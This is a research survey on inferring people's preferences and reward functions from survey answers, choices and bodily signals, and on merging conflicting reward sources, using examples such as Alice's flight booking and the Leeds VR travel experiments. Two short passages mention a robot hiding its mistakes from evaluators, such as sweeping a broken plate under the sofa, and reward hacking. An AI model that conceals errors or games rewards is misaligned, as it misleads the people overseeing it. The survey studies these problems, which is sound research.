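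Méango and colleagues relax both requirements. They assume only that the same unobserved traits, such as a taste for leisure, influence a person's answers and her later actions. The answers can be wrong by any amount, as long as they help to identify what kind of person gave them. For instance, one job-seeker might report a 90% chance of accepting a job whatever it pays, while another might report 90% if the wage is high and 10% if it isn't. Both may be overoptimistic, but the second clearly cares more about pay.

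The researchers use this method to study whether poor health makes people stop working. Simply comparing healthy and unhealthy people could be misleading, because the two groups may also differ in their taste for leisure. When the answers and actions come from the same people, the researchers compare people who gave the same answers about their future but whose health turned out differently. They then average these comparisons over the answers in the whole population. If the answers and actions come from different people, the researchers calculate the smallest and largest effects compatible with both data sets, across every possible pairing of answers with actions.

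Their data come from a long-running survey of older Americans. In 2016, interviewers asked some participants under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years' time if their health was good and if it was poor, and in 2018 they recorded what had happened. Based on the answers alone, poor health raised the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The effect estimated from actual behaviour was smaller, and the combined estimate was close to it. Méango and colleagues conclude that hypothetical bias mattered more here than hidden differences between healthy and unhealthy people.

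This conclusion assumes that the answers capture those differences. If the answers were mostly noise, sorting people by them would change nothing, and the combined estimate would be close to the one from behaviour anyway.

The method also forecasts what people would do rather than producing a reward function. It would use the dieter's statement that she wants no cake to help identify her as the kind of person who says such things, and then base its forecast on what people like her actually eat. Her statement is also evidence of what she approves of, but the method would not use it that way.

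### The hybrid choice model

Bodily signals don't fit easily into a model that contains only attributes and choices. An analyst could treat skin conductance as one more attribute of the bus, but Hancock, Hess and Choudhury (2025), in *Beyond utility*, warn that using such data directly as explanatory variables can bias the results. A *hybrid choice model* instead assumes a hidden state, such as stress, that influences the person's choices, ratings and bodily signals together. In its simplest form, it consists of four equations:

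stress = γ × features of the trip + noise

utility = taste × attributes + ω × stress + noise

skin conductance = constant + θ × stress + noise

hidden satisfaction = κ × stress + noise

An ordered logit then turns hidden satisfaction into a rating. The coefficients γ, ω, θ and κ all come from the data.

The analyst doesn't know how stressed anyone was, so the hybrid model multiplies the probabilities of the choice, the signal and the rating at each possible level of stress. It then averages these products, giving more weight to the likelier levels. This allows stress to link the three sources, whereas the earlier product formula assumed that only the reward links them. For example, a stressful bus ride can produce sweaty hands, a bad rating and a decision to drive next time.

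A hybrid model also estimates the sign of the signal from people's choices, whereas McDuff and Kapoor had to decide in advance that a calm driver was better off. Because ω can be positive or negative, the data could show that people avoid stressful trips or seek them out. The sign shows what people are drawn to rather than what they enjoy or approve of.

*A methodological framework to incorporate psychophysiological indicators into transportation modeling*, by Castro, Guevara and Jimenez-Molina, shows how to add bodily signals to this kind of model. The signals are meant to measure things that transport models usually leave out, such as the stress of waiting or the effort of standing. Leaving these out can also distort the other coefficients. If the shortest route is usually the most crowded, for example, people who avoid crowds will seem not to mind long journeys. Questions after the trip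 can help, but they rely on memory, and people don't want to fill in a questionnaire every minute while they travel.

Castro and colleagues summarise a sensor's many readings for the whole trip, because an exact calculation would have to average over the possible levels of stress at each reading. They tested the method with simulated data and ran a prototype field experiment with one traveller in Santiago. They also argue that people can't falsify their bodily signals. This is a fair argument against relying on questionnaires, although a hot bus can still cause a misleading reading.

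### Driving, riding and choosing again in Leeds

The most complete test of this idea is Henríquez-Jara, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling the effect of travel experiences in modal choice using virtual reality*. At the University of Leeds, 71 people took part in a first wave of experiments, 50 of them came back for a second and 45 for a third. Each wave offered three ways to travel:

- car, bus or ride-hailing in the first wave
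- car, private self-driving car or shared self-driving car in the second
- air taxi, hyperloop (a very fast train in a tube) or ordinary train in the third

Participants completed four rounds per wave. In each round, they saw a table comparing travel options by price, time and other attributes, and chose one. They then took that trip in a virtual-reality headset, where ten seconds stood for a minute of travel. In the first two waves, anyone who chose the car had to drive it with a steering wheel and pedals. A sensor measured skin conductance 120 times a second. After the trip, participants saw the same table again and could change their choice. At the end of the session, they rated their satisfaction with each trip from 1 to 5.

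The researchers fitted one likelihood to the skin conductance, the satisfaction ratings and the choices made before and after each trip. Stress on a trip could affect the choice right after it and the first choice in the next round. The choice after the trip also depended on the utility from before the trip, multiplied by μ. Because the noise had the same spread in both choices, μ is the ratio of their scales, as in a model that pools a survey with real choices.

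In the first wave, μ was indistinguishable from zero. The second choices were almost unrelated to the attributes in the table, and most people kept their first choice. In the other two waves, μ was between about 0.7 and 0.9 and not clearly different from 1, so the attributes seem to have mattered roughly as much after the trip as before.

#### Stress and the next choice

In the first wave, people who had been more stressed while driving were less likely to choose the car in the next round. In the model where latent stress was the only effect carried over between rounds, the coefficient ω for the car was −0.79. This means that one more unit of stress reduced the odds of choosing the car again by about 55%, where a unit is the standard deviation of the part of stress that trips and personal characteristics don't explain. Someone who would otherwise have chosen the car half the time would choose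 it 31% of the time. Stress on buses and in ride-hailing cars had no clear effect.

The car's stress coefficient may partly reflect a wish to try something else after driving, as well as the effect of stress. The term applies only after a person has driven, and driving was much more stressful than ride-hailing. Adding two terms for habit and variety-seeking shrank the coefficient to −0.68 and left it just short of the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test. Those terms were also the same for every way of travelling, so they couldn't capture a desire to switch away from the car in particular.

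The first wave has other problems. Cost had no detectable effect on people's choices, and the estimates imply that they preferred longer walks and waits. Henríquez-Jara and colleagues suggest that participants found the familiar options boring and didn't engage much with the task.

In the second wave, the coefficient for stress in the car was again negative (−0.36 in the simpler model and −0.45 in the fuller one), but neither estimate was clearly different from zero. In the third wave, stress had no significant effect on any choice, and no way of travelling was clearly more stressful than another. Stress did not make people change their minds immediately after a trip in any wave. Adding stress improved the fit to people's choices only in the first wave, and that comparison is unreliable because the models with and without stress seem to have used different numbers of choices.

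#### What the sensor measured

In the first two waves, drivers had to steer, brake and find a parking space, while everybody else sat and watched. Henríquez-Jara and colleagues acknowledge that this extra activity may have caused the measured stress, so the results don't necessarily show that driving feels bad. The third wave makes the extra activity a more plausible cause, because nobody had to steer and the differences between ways of travelling disappeared.

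Skin conductance shows only arousal. In the second wave, measured stress was higher during smooth driving than during jerky driving. The researchers suggest that aggressive driving may have seemed faster, so a smooth ride made people impatient. The sensor might equally have picked up excitement or concentration.

Reducing each recording to three summaries, such as its average and maximum, avoids counting thousands of readings as separate pieces of evidence. But the likelihood still treats the three summaries as independent given the level of stress, even though they come from the same recording, so anything else that raises all three will look like stress. The researchers controlled for time spent in the experiment and for alcohol, but not for hand movement.

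Latent stress had no significant relationship with stated satisfaction in any of the three waves. The estimated coefficient was slightly negative in the first and slightly positive in the other two. The data are too limited to show that stress and stated satisfaction reflect different things. In the first wave, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.65 to 0.39. At the lower end, each extra unit of stress would almost halve the odds of giving a higher rating. Participants also rated all four trips at the end of the session, so they may not have remembered the differences clearly.

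Participants made all their choices in a laboratory, not on real trips. The researchers encouraged them to choose as they would in real life, but nobody paid a fare or missed an appointment as a result. The experiment combined survey choices, ratings and a bodily signal, but it had no market choices, which economists use as an anchor. People who dropped out had reported more motion sickness than those who stayed, so the sample became less typical over time.

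### Emotions on the way across Santiago

In the Santiago study, *Identifying instant utility (latent emotion) triggers using psychophysiological indicators*, Henríquez-Jara, Guevara and Jiménez used data from 44 travellers on real journeys. The travellers wore a wristband that measured skin conductance, skin temperature and heart rate, and they reported their emotions during the trip and again afterwards. An observer noted what happened during the trip, and other sensors recorded noise, light and humidity.

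The Santiago study builds on a distinction by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues. *Instant utility* is how good or bad an experience feels at one moment, *experienced utility* is the total over the whole experience, and *remembered utility* is how good it seems in retrospect. Instant utility closely resembles a reward, which makes experienced utility the undiscounted return. The study is therefore more relevant to reward functions than most choice models, which estimate only one number for an entire trip.

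The researchers fitted separate models for valence and arousal, each using both the reported emotions and the wristband readings as evidence. Fast journeys on good buses had the most positive effect on mood, and well-lit places also helped. On average, pleasant moments went with more sweating and cooler skin. In the Leeds study, a similar increase in skin conductance counted as stress, so a robot that applied one study's interpretation to the other could mistake pleasure for stress, or stress for pleasure.

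In the journal version, *Identifying instant utility using psychophysiological indicators in a transport experiment*, Henríquez-Jara, Guevara and Jimenez-Molina (2025) conclude that instant utility affects bodily signals differently in different people, even within Santiago, so researchers need to account for individual differences when interpreting those signals.

Several environmental factors had a significant effect on emotions when the researchers included the wristband data, but none did when they left it out. Henríquez-Jara and colleagues take this as evidence that the signals are essential. It could also mean that some of these factors affected the signals without affecting the emotions. Humid air, for instance, can change how much people sweat, and humidity was one of the factors that appeared to make people sadder. The journal version also uses environmental data to control for changes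 in the signals, which should reduce this problem, but it is difficult to separate a factor's effect on the signals from its effect on emotions when the same measurement is used to estimate both.

Travellers remembered their trips as about 6% less pleasant than the average of what they had reported on the way. Henríquez-Jara and colleagues call this a biased memory and argue that choices shouldn't be used to infer satisfaction, because people choose according to what they remember. This is a good argument if the memory is wrong, but a traveller who gives extra weight to ten frightening minutes may remember the trip accurately and disagree that every minute should count equally. The usual formula for the return also counts every minute equally, apart from discounting.

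### Signals about how people decide

Bodily signals can also provide evidence about how someone reaches a decision, which is the use that Hancock and Choudhury (2023), in *Utilising physiological data for augmenting travel choice models*, emphasise. Hancock, Hess and Choudhury's 2025 study tries this with *decision field theory*, a model from psychology in which preferences build up while a person thinks. At each step, she attends to one attribute and compares the options on it:

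new preferences = feedback × old preferences + comparison on the current attribute + noise

The feedback term determines how much of her old preferences she keeps and how strongly similar options compete. In the version used here, she stops after a certain number of steps and chooses the option she prefers at that point.

Each attribute has two numbers, one for how often the person attends to it and one for how much it matters when she does. Choices alone contain too little information to estimate both well. Eye tracking might help, because it shows where people look.

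Hancock and colleagues tested this on data from 38 people who each chose between three apartments 45 times. Every apartment had star ratings for transport, size, condition and kitchen. After people who failed attention checks were removed and the data were cleaned further, 1,430 choices remained. The log-likelihoods imply the following geometric mean probabilities for the apartment people chose.

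| Model | Without eye tracking | With eye tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 39.5% | 42.0% |
| Decision field theory | 39.7% | 42.3% |

Guessing would give 33.3%. Eye tracking improved the fit far more than the change of theory did. Decision field theory fitted slightly better when gaze influenced how much an attribute mattered than when it influenced how often people attended to it, although the researchers found the second option more intuitive.

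Gaze may have improved the predictions partly because people's choices affected where they looked. The tracker recorded their eyes while they were choosing, and someone who had already settled on an apartment may have kept looking at its five-star kitchen. The improvement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that gaze reveals what people value.

The second data set came from 41 people in a driving simulator, who had to decide when a gap in traffic was large enough to cross a junction. They did this once without time pressure and once when they believed they were running late and would lose money. A wristband measured their heart rate and skin conductance, and a camera system tracked their eyes. Even without these signals, decision field theory fitted better than the logit model, with a log-likelihood of −101 against −118, although it had two more free parameters.

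Hancock and colleagues then added stress to decision field theory in two ways. Stress could shift the driver's initial preference for crossing or waiting, or change the amount of noise in her deliberation. They report that the bodily signals improved the model more when used to adjust parts of the decision process, such as the noise, than when added by simpler methods.

More noise means a lower rationality parameter, so a bodily signal could help a robot judge how much to trust a choice, even if the signal doesn't indicate how good the options are. If the dieter chose almost at random when she was tense, the robot could give her tense evenings less weight than her calm ones. But stress can also push choices in a particular direction. Earlier simulator studies found that stressed drivers accept smaller gaps, and a dieter who always reaches for cake after a bad day isn't choosing at random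 either. The robot would miss this pattern if it treated her stress as noise, but if it treated stress as part of her taste, it would conclude that she likes cake more on bad days.

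## What should a learner believe when the sources contradict each other?

Suppose Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always picks cake. She may have mentioned toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and give in when she sees the cake. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, start from this example and argue that a learner that finds such a conflict should become less certain about what Alice wants, since at least one of its observation models must be wrong. Multiplying the likelihoods can instead make the learner more certain.

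### Why multiplying the likelihoods fails

When Alice's words and choices conflict, the observation models make at least one of them improbable under every candidate reward function, so the product of the two likelihoods is always tiny. Dividing the products by their sum hides this, because the candidate with the largest product can then look almost certain, as indifference did in the earlier calculation.

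Suppose a learner has two estimates of how much Alice minds paying an extra dollar, −1 from her words and −9 from her choices. It assumes that each estimate is the truth plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If it starts with no opinion and multiplies the likelihoods, its belief is a bell curve centred on −5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. Both estimates lie more than five standard deviations from the centre, so the learner is practically sure that both sources are wrong. The curve would have been just as narrow if both estimates had been −5, because its width depends only on the assumed noise.

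The conflict makes the sum that the learner divides by much smaller. In this model, a gap of 8 between the estimates is about nine million times less likely than no gap. An analyst who checks the sum before normalising will see that something is wrong with the model, but not what the problem is.

### Behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

The obvious remedy is a better model of how Alice chooses, with room for weak will and other biases. Ideally, the learner would work out this model from her behaviour at the same time as her reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone doesn't contain enough information for this. They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns her reward function into behaviour, including all her skills, biases and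 lapses:

planner(reward function) = behaviour

Even if the learner already knew what the person would do in every possible situation, every reward function would fit, because for each one some planner would turn it into the observed behaviour. Here are five of the pairs of reward function and planner that fit a woman who always eats the cake.

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Cake is good for her | She does what is best for her |
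| Cake is bad for her | She gives in to temptation |
| 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| 0 for everything | She acts as she does whatever the rewards are |

Watching her in a second kitchen can reduce some of the ambiguities described earlier, but not this one, since the learner already knows how she would behave there. An agent that assumes nothing about the planner also risks high regret, because whatever it does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret under some reward function.

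Scientists choosing between many explanations usually prefer the simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the last three pairs in the table are among the simplest, because a program that can reproduce the woman's behaviour needs only a few more lines to build any of them. A realistic pair would need a lot of detail about her biases. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, can influence how much people will pay for things. A realistic planner would have to specify how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

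Every realistic pair also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person wants the exact opposite and always acts against that desire. A preference for simple explanations therefore can't even determine whether the woman loves cake or hates it.

These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems a mild condition. The claim that realistic pairs are longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. The mirror image is a problem even if that conjecture is false.

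People still routinely guess each other's wishes, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone, they argue. An analyst using the standard choice model makes such an assumption by taking the rationality parameter to be positive. So a learner can still infer what people want, but only if someone chooses its assumptions.

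### Do words and bodily signals escape the problem?

Alice could tell the robot that cake is her weakness. But speaking is also behaviour, so a learner that knows everything she would do already knows how she would answer every question. The proof still applies, and one of the planners that fit her behaviour makes her say the opposite of what she wants. The learner can rule this out only by assuming that she means what she says. That is much safer than assuming she always chooses well, and it is probably enough to settle the sign of her reward function.

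Knowing how much of a person's behaviour is a mistake is not enough to tell a learner what she values, because her own judgements can change too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements about their own values change with the order of the questions. In an experiment by Slovic and Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other one.

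The learner also needs to know what the speaker has seen. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses people who evaluate an AI system but see only part of what it does. It constructs a reward function that fits all their evaluations but gives the system an incentive to hide its mistakes. For example, if a household robot sweeps a broken plate under the sofa, an owner who didn't see the plate may sincerely rate the robot's work highly.

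People may also choose their words to teach the robot rather than just to report what they want. Kaufmann and colleagues describe work by Milli and Dragan in which a learner that mistook literal feedback for teaching always did worse than one that made the opposite mistake. A robot that can't tell which kind of feedback it is getting should therefore probably treat it as literal.

Bodily and brain signals seem more promising because they can provide evidence about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who has a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, but both can lead her to call. She has judged either from the cards that she will probably win, if she wants the money, or from Bob's confidence that she will probably lose, if she wants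 to flatter him.

Someone who could look inside her head might tell these apart, but only if they knew which brain state means "I will probably win". Neurons don't come with labels, so researchers have to supply the meaning through a decoder's training data or a theory. The proof is about behaviour, so it doesn't strictly cover bodily signals, but interpreting them takes an assumption of the same kind. Even a perfect measurement of "wanting" wouldn't show that the robot should give people what they "want".

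### How much does a small error in the model matter?

No model of a person will be perfect, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a nearly correct model can give a reward function that is far from correct. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward function is very different from the inferred one. This person has to deviate from the model at precisely the observed actions, which is unlikely in practice.

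More encouragingly, Hong and colleagues also proved that the average squared error in the reward weights is at most proportional to the error in the model, provided that behaviour responds to rewards in a regular way. For instance, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never cause her to switch to vanilla. This condition doesn't always hold, but small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward when they tested a grid world and a lunar landing game, using both simulated biases and data from real players.

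Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they proved that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a reward function that ranks courses of action very differently from the true one. The hidden bonuses described earlier help explain why. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.91 and infers a reward function that gives 910 points for entering the kitchen and takes away 1,000 for leaving one step later. At 0.91 these cancel out, so the learner can't detect them. If the person's discount factor is really 0.90, every visit to the kitchen is worth 10 points, which may outweigh everything she cares about.

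This worst case depends on the learner considering reward functions with enormous hidden bonuses. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some candidates in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward function is not among those ruled out.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in its setting, a wrong rationality parameter only rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged. When the learner combines two sources, a wrong parameter can change the ranking, as the earlier calculation about Alice showed.

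In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that a learner's wrong assumption that people are noisily rational did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a person walks to a nearby reward because she looks at most four steps ahead and never notices a better one further away. The learner concludes that the nearby reward is at least about as good as the distant one. It would make the same mistake about a dieter who wasn't thinking about June. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that models that include such biases have usually assumed that people's behaviour follows a fixed rule, although people learn from experience.

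### Booking a flight for Alice

Krasheninnikov and colleagues accept that the models will be wrong and ask what a learner should believe in that case. They start with two finished reward functions, one from each source, and assume that each is a weighted sum of known features. From these, they aim to produce a probability distribution over possible true reward functions.

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant has to book a flight for Alice. She has said she wants the shortest one, which implies reward weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. But she has usually taken cheaper flights, which implies −9 per dollar and −1 per hour.

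| Flight | Score from her words | Score from her past choices | Score from the average weights | Best when her words get this share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 | Below 12.5% |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 | 12.5% to 59% |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 | 59% to 81% |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 | Above 81% |

Her words favour the one-hour flight and her past choices favour the $1 flight. The average of the two sets of weights, −5 and −5, favours the five-hour flight for $2, which isn't the best flight according to either source. It is still a reasonable choice, because if one of the sources is exactly right, the $2 flight scores at most 29 points less than the best one, while the cheapest or the fastest could score 64 points less.

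An assistant that keeps only the average has no record of the disagreement, so it books the flight without asking. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think it should instead give some probability to reward functions that favour each of the four flights, and check with Alice before booking.

### Four requirements for the combined belief

Krasheninnikov and colleagues set out four properties, or *desiderata*, that the distribution should ideally have.

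1. **It should allow for errors in single features.** Each source may have got some weights right and others wrong. Alice's true weights could then be −1 and −1, or −9 and −9, as well as the two original pairs. All these *feature mixes* should remain possible.
2. **It should include intermediate trade-offs.** Alice's words imply that she would pay $9 to save an hour, and her past choices imply about 11 cents. Every value in between should remain possible.
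3. **It should be informative about good behaviour.** If both reward functions lead to the same behaviour, the combined belief should too. In the strong version, this applies to each feature separately. If both would have a robot use soap for the washing-up, it shouldn't need to ask about soap, even if they disagree about everything else. The medium version applies only when the two lead to the same behaviour in every respect, and the weak version only when all the feature mixes do.
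4. **It should be balanced.** The behaviour favoured by each source should be about equally likely, so that one source doesn't win just because its numbers are larger.

The first and third requirements conflict. Treating every feature mix as possible protects the learner when both sources are partly wrong, but some of those mixes lead to behaviour that neither source supports. Ruling out such behaviour makes the belief more useful, but it also rules out the truth if both sources are wrong in the same way. For example, if Alice has an allergy she doesn't know about, she may both say she likes and choose a food that is bad for her.

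### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Their main proposal, *Multitask Inverse Reward Design* (MIRD), mixes the behaviour that the two reward functions lead to instead of mixing their weights.

1. Draw a random share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a number of runs in the environment. In each one, a noisily rational agent pursues the first reward function with probability b and the second with probability 1 − b.
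3. Use IRL to find the single reward function that best explains all these runs together.
4. Repeat with a new b each time. The resulting reward functions form the distribution.

The IRL method in step 3 finds a reward function that leads to the same average features as the simulated runs. If 30% of the runs make cake and 70% make toast, an agent with the inferred reward function will also make cake about 30% of the time. This gives MIRD a guarantee about the worst outcome. Provided that the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, the true return from following any reward function in the distribution is

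b × (true return from following the first) + (1 − b) × (true return from following the second)

An average can't be lower than the smaller of the two values being averaged, so no reward function in the distribution leads to a worse result, on average, than the worse of the two originals. This guarantee doesn't help if both originals are terrible.

For the same reason, the result can at best match the better of the two originals, which matters when the truth lies between them. Suppose Alice really values an hour at one dollar. The cheapest and fastest flights then both cost her the equivalent of $10, while the $2 flight costs her $7. Since the $2 flight isn't the best choice according to either source, MIRD would hardly ever book it.

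The inferred weights can also be strange. If half of the simulated trips use the $1 flight and half the $9 flight, with a rationality parameter of 1, the weights that best explain them are about +2.3 per dollar and +2.3 per hour, which would mean that Alice likes paying more and spending longer on the plane. These weights reproduce the mixture because they make the two middle flights unattractive, but in another market they would favour the longest and most expensive flight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that MIRD doesn't cover all the intermediate trade-offs when the sources disagree on more than one feature. They also warn that a distribution intended for a new environment needs to contain the true reward function, not just one that leads to the right behaviour in the old environment.

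MIRD takes its name and its main assumption from *Inverse Reward Design*, an earlier method for reward functions written by engineers. Engineers usually adjust a reward function until the behaviour looks right, so the behaviour is better evidence of what they want than the numbers in the function. This argument is weaker for a reward function inferred from Alice's words, because nobody has checked what behaviour it leads to.

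A second version, MIRD-IF, simulates behaviour under every feature mix instead of only the two original reward functions. For the flights, the $2 option is best under both additional mixes, so the compromise is possible again. But the number of mixes doubles with each feature on which the sources disagree, so ten such features give 1,024 mixes.

### The simpler alternatives

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared both versions with five methods that work on the weights directly.

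| Method | Strongest version of informativeness it meets | Includes all feature mixes | Includes intermediate trade-offs | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two reward functions | Medium | No | No | No |
| Bell curve around the average | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weighted averages of the two | Medium | No | No | Roughly |
| Weighted averages of all feature mixes | Weak | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
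| All feature mixes, equally likely | Weak | Yes | No | Yes |
| MIRD | Strong | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No method has all the properties. Multiplying the likelihoods under the noise model described earlier produces a bell curve, which gives every reward function some probability and so includes all the mixes and trade-offs. But including the true reward function helps little when its probability is close to zero, as it can be when the sources are far apart.

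The sum and the weighted averages fail the strong version of informativeness because a compromise can lose something that both sources would have led to. For example, one reward function may lead to the café with the best cake and the other to the café with the best toast, with both cafés close to home. The sum may lead to a third café that has quite good cake and toast but is an hour away.

### Cake, toast and pasta in a toy kitchen

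Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods in a small simulated kitchen on a grid. The agent can turn flour into dough, and dough into either cake or avocado toast. It can also turn flour directly into pasta. None of these steps can be undone, so making dough rules out pasta but keeps both cake and toast possible.

The agent uses a version of *attainable utility preservation*, a method for avoiding irreversible side effects. It picks the action with the highest

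long-run value − λ × expected loss of options

The agent measures the loss of options by calculating, for each reward function in the distribution, how much less of that reward it could still obtain after the action than after doing nothing. It ignores gains and averages the losses. The number λ determines how cautious the agent is. Earlier versions penalised whole plans, but this one penalises only the next action, so the agent can start cooking and stop just before a step that would rule out something valuable.

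In the first test, one reward function gave 3 points for cake and the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. If each source may be wrong about individual features, the true reward might be for pasta alone, so the agent should leave the flour untouched. The agent did this under MIRD-IF, the bell curve and the two other methods that include all mixes of features. It made dough under MIRD and the weighted averages of the two reward functions, and under their sum it went on to make cake or toast.

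But neither original reward function leads to pasta, so the agent should make dough according to the strong version of informativeness. The methods that had just failed now passed, and vice versa. The results can't show which is better, because that depends on how far the designer trusts the sources.

In the second test, both sources favoured cake, one with a weight of 1 and the other with about 0.1. The second weight came from an algorithm that inferred from a cake already in the kitchen that somebody had wanted one. Every method except the bell curve led the agent to make another cake. The bell curve still gave a probability of about 22% to cake being bad.

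In the third test, one source gave 1 point for toast and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 for cake. Ideally the agent would make dough and then stop. When it used the sum of the two rewards, it always made toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favor the source with the larger reward, but with them the agent sometimes did nothing. This is because IRL can infer negative rewards for cake and dough from a run of toast-making, which makes the agent less likely to make dough.

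This was a toy experiment with one tiny kitchen and five random seeds, and the researchers wrote most of the reward functions by hand. It used no statements or choices from real people, so it didn't test a conflict between what people say and what they do. The researchers also decided in advance what the agent ought to do in each test, and the results mostly confirm properties they had already derived mathematically.

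MIRD would be hard to use outside such a kitchen. It needs a model of how the environment works and has to run a complete IRL calculation for every reward function it adds to the distribution. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggested ways to extend it to more realistic environments but didn't test any of them.

### When to ask and when to wait

Keeping a distribution over weights may make no difference if the assistant can never find out more about Alice. If it thinks her words and her past choices are equally likely to be right, each flight's expected score equals its score under the average weights, so it books the $2 flight whether it uses the distribution or the average. The distribution becomes useful when the assistant can ask Alice a question. If her answer would reveal which source is right, the expected score rises from −35 to −18, so asking is worth up to 17 points of her time and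 patience.

Asking is less straightforward when the person's words are one of the conflicting sources. If the assistant asks Alice which kind of flight she prefers, she may repeat that she wants the shortest. The assistant would learn more by telling her that she usually books the cheapest flight and offering a concrete trade-off, such as saving four hours by paying one more dollar. It would still have to decide whether her answer should outweigh her habits.

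The 2021 experiment didn't test asking questions, although this was one of the distribution's two main purposes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues speculate that questions will also need to be relevant and timely, so that a robot doesn't ask about wall paint when it should be baking a cake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives similar advice for computer networks. A program should explain the trade-off and ask for confirmation before changing how traffic is routed if it isn't sure the operator would approve.

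If nobody is available to answer, the agent can prefer actions it can reverse, such as booking a refundable ticket. But the formula in the kitchen experiment compares every action with doing nothing, so it never penalizes waiting, even though waiting can also be irreversible if a flight sells out.

Too much caution can also make a policy worse. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a standard cautious method, which evaluates each policy under the worst plausible reward function. At its peak, the method scored lower on a separate measure of quality than an ordinary training algorithm that used the learned reward without adjustment.

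A milder option is to be cautious only where people disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward where human ratings vary a lot, which discourages the agent from pursuing a high score that may not be real. For the dieter, the robot would put less effort into the disputed cake and more into things everyone agrees are good for her.

### Learning which source to trust

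Multiplying likelihoods is still common. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) multiply the likelihoods of comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops in *MAVRL*. Their method also estimates how uncertain the reward is for each state and action. They report that learning from several kinds of feedback worked better than learning from one. But the method cannot represent two sources that reflect different wishes.

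*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) comes closer to Alice's problem by giving each source its own distorted reward function. It limits how far each source's answers can deviate in total from those of an ideal judge. This limit makes it possible to prove guarantees about the agent's performance, but the approach still assumes a single ideal judge.

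*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns from the data how far to trust each source. The method gives every source a trust value that works like a rationality parameter but can be negative. A source with a positive value counts as evidence for what it reports, one near zero has almost no effect, and one with a negative value counts as evidence for the opposite. In simulations where most sources were reliable, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time. It also trained better agents than several rival methods on four simulated control tasks.

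The method needs that reliable majority because reversing the reward function and all the trust values fits the data equally well. This is a simple case of the mirror image that Armstrong and Mindermann described. With only two sources, there is no majority to break the tie. Alice's data would fit equally well whether she likes cake and says the opposite of what she wants, or likes toast and picks the opposite.

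A bodily signal could provide a third source of evidence, but not if its decoder was trained on Alice's ratings or purchases. In that case, the researchers' choice of training data would largely determine how the conflict was resolved.

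## How can separate reward functions be put on one scale and merged?

Most methods for handling conflicting sources assume that a person has one true reward function and that her words and choices are imperfect evidence of it. An analyst who thinks liking, wanting and approving are different things has no reason to assume this. He can estimate a separate reward function for each and then merge them with an *aggregation rule*, a formula that turns several reward functions into one. Nandi proposed this in 2018, using the example of Bob, who is on a diet but has a sweet tooth.

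| | Ate sugar | Saw sugar and refused it | Never saw sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wanting | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Approving | −10 | 5 | 5 |
| Sum | 15 | −15 | 5 |

Nandi doesn't add the numbers up, but a sum is the obvious thing to try first. It favours eating sugar, by 15 to 5.

### The problem of units

If the questionnaire had used a scale twice as long, Bob would have expressed the same opinions as −20, 10 and 10. The sum for eating sugar would fall to 5, and the sum for never seeing it would rise to 10. A robot that followed the sum would hide the sugar, although nothing about Bob had changed.

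Ratings, choices and bodily signals don't fix the unit of reward, so the data don't show whether a point of approval is worth as much as a point of liking. Choice modellers can estimate the ratio between two scales because they assume the same tastes underlie both, but three reward functions that were learned separately share only the states they score.

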